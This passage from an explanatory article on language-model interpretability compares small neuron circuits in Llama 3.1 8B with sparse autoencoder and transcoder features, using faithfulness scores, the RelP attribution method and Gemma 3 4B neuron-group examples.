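Here m is the average difference between the logits, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the right verb's logit is higher by 4 in the whole model, by 3.6 in the circuit and by 0 in the fully averaged model, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the others unchanged, to check that little of the ability lay outside the circuit.

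About 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. These figures count each neuron once per token, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million neurons. The attention layers kept running, so these neurons did not do the task alone.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues trace part of this gap to researchers treating the MLP layer's outputs as neurons. Each output is a sum over all the layer's neurons, with no activation function of its own, and circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger. The rest of the gap came from the attribution method, integrated gradients, which needed ten passes through the model and gave noisy estimates. The newer RelP method holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given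 text and needs only one pass. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

Subject-verb agreement is a favourable test, because a model needs it constantly and may well devote neurons to it. One neuron in the circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a harder test, because it takes two steps of reasoning. The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state".

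Some single neurons also had large effects. For example, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals. But the researchers concede that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to cluster them. They mention semi-NMF as compatible with their approach.

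### How both results can hold

The studies measure different things. The agreement test ranks neurons by their effect on the difference between two answers, so it measures no effect for a neuron that promotes both equally. Such a test would show almost no effect for the shared core in GPT-2 Large on a choice between Monday and Tuesday, because the core raises Monday's logit by 5.8 and Tuesday's by 5.7. Monday's exclusive neurons raise Monday's logit by 2.0 and lower Tuesday's by 0.8, a difference of 2.8. The core has a much larger effect on whether the model names a day at all, but a circuit for choosing between two days could leave it out. A model can therefore have a small circuit for a choice and a larger group of neurons for the concept behind it.

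The two results are also closer in size than they seem. A semi-NMF group contains about 1% of a layer's neurons, and a circuit of 200 neurons is itself a combination. Whether each neuron has its own meaning remains in dispute. A small circuit doesn't establish that it does, because a neuron can be essential to the choice between "has" and "have" and still respond to something unrelated in other texts.

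In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In one transcoder, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of features matched a neuron this way, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. Early layers had almost no such features. The learned features that fire most in later layers are thus largely copies of neurons.

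The copies were also more reproducible than the other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. In another test, they kept only the most active neurons at each token and added a trained linear correction. The resulting model's text predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models built from transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. As with the image classifiers, reconstructing the activations more accurately did not guarantee closer agreement with the network's answers.

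Learned features did better in the researchers' other tests. On an automated measure of consistency, neurons scored about as high as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were used, but noticeably lower over their full range. Neurons also missed narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

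One of their examples shows how a few polysemantic neurons can combine into something more specific. Given the Russian word for "red" to translate, Gemma 3 4B activates a neuron in layer 22 that responds to "red" but also to "transparent", and another that responds to colours in general. It has no neuron there just for red. One transcoder feature, however, fires most strongly only on "red", and its output direction is approximately

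$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

where each n is the output direction of a neuron. Neuron 5039 is the one for red and transparent things, 7405 is the one for colours, and the other two respond to fragments such as "rid" and "R". The cosine between this combination and the feature is 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. In effect, the feature is a neuron group with four members. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary, and a different transcoder, applied to the same text, mostly copied the individual neurons, including the confusion between red and transparent.

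They also trained a transcoder with an extra term that pushes each feature towards a combination of four neurons. The unexplained share of variance rose by only 0.018, so features can stay close to small neuron groups without losing much accuracy. About 67% of the features ended up close to a single neuron, although training also started from the neurons' own directions.
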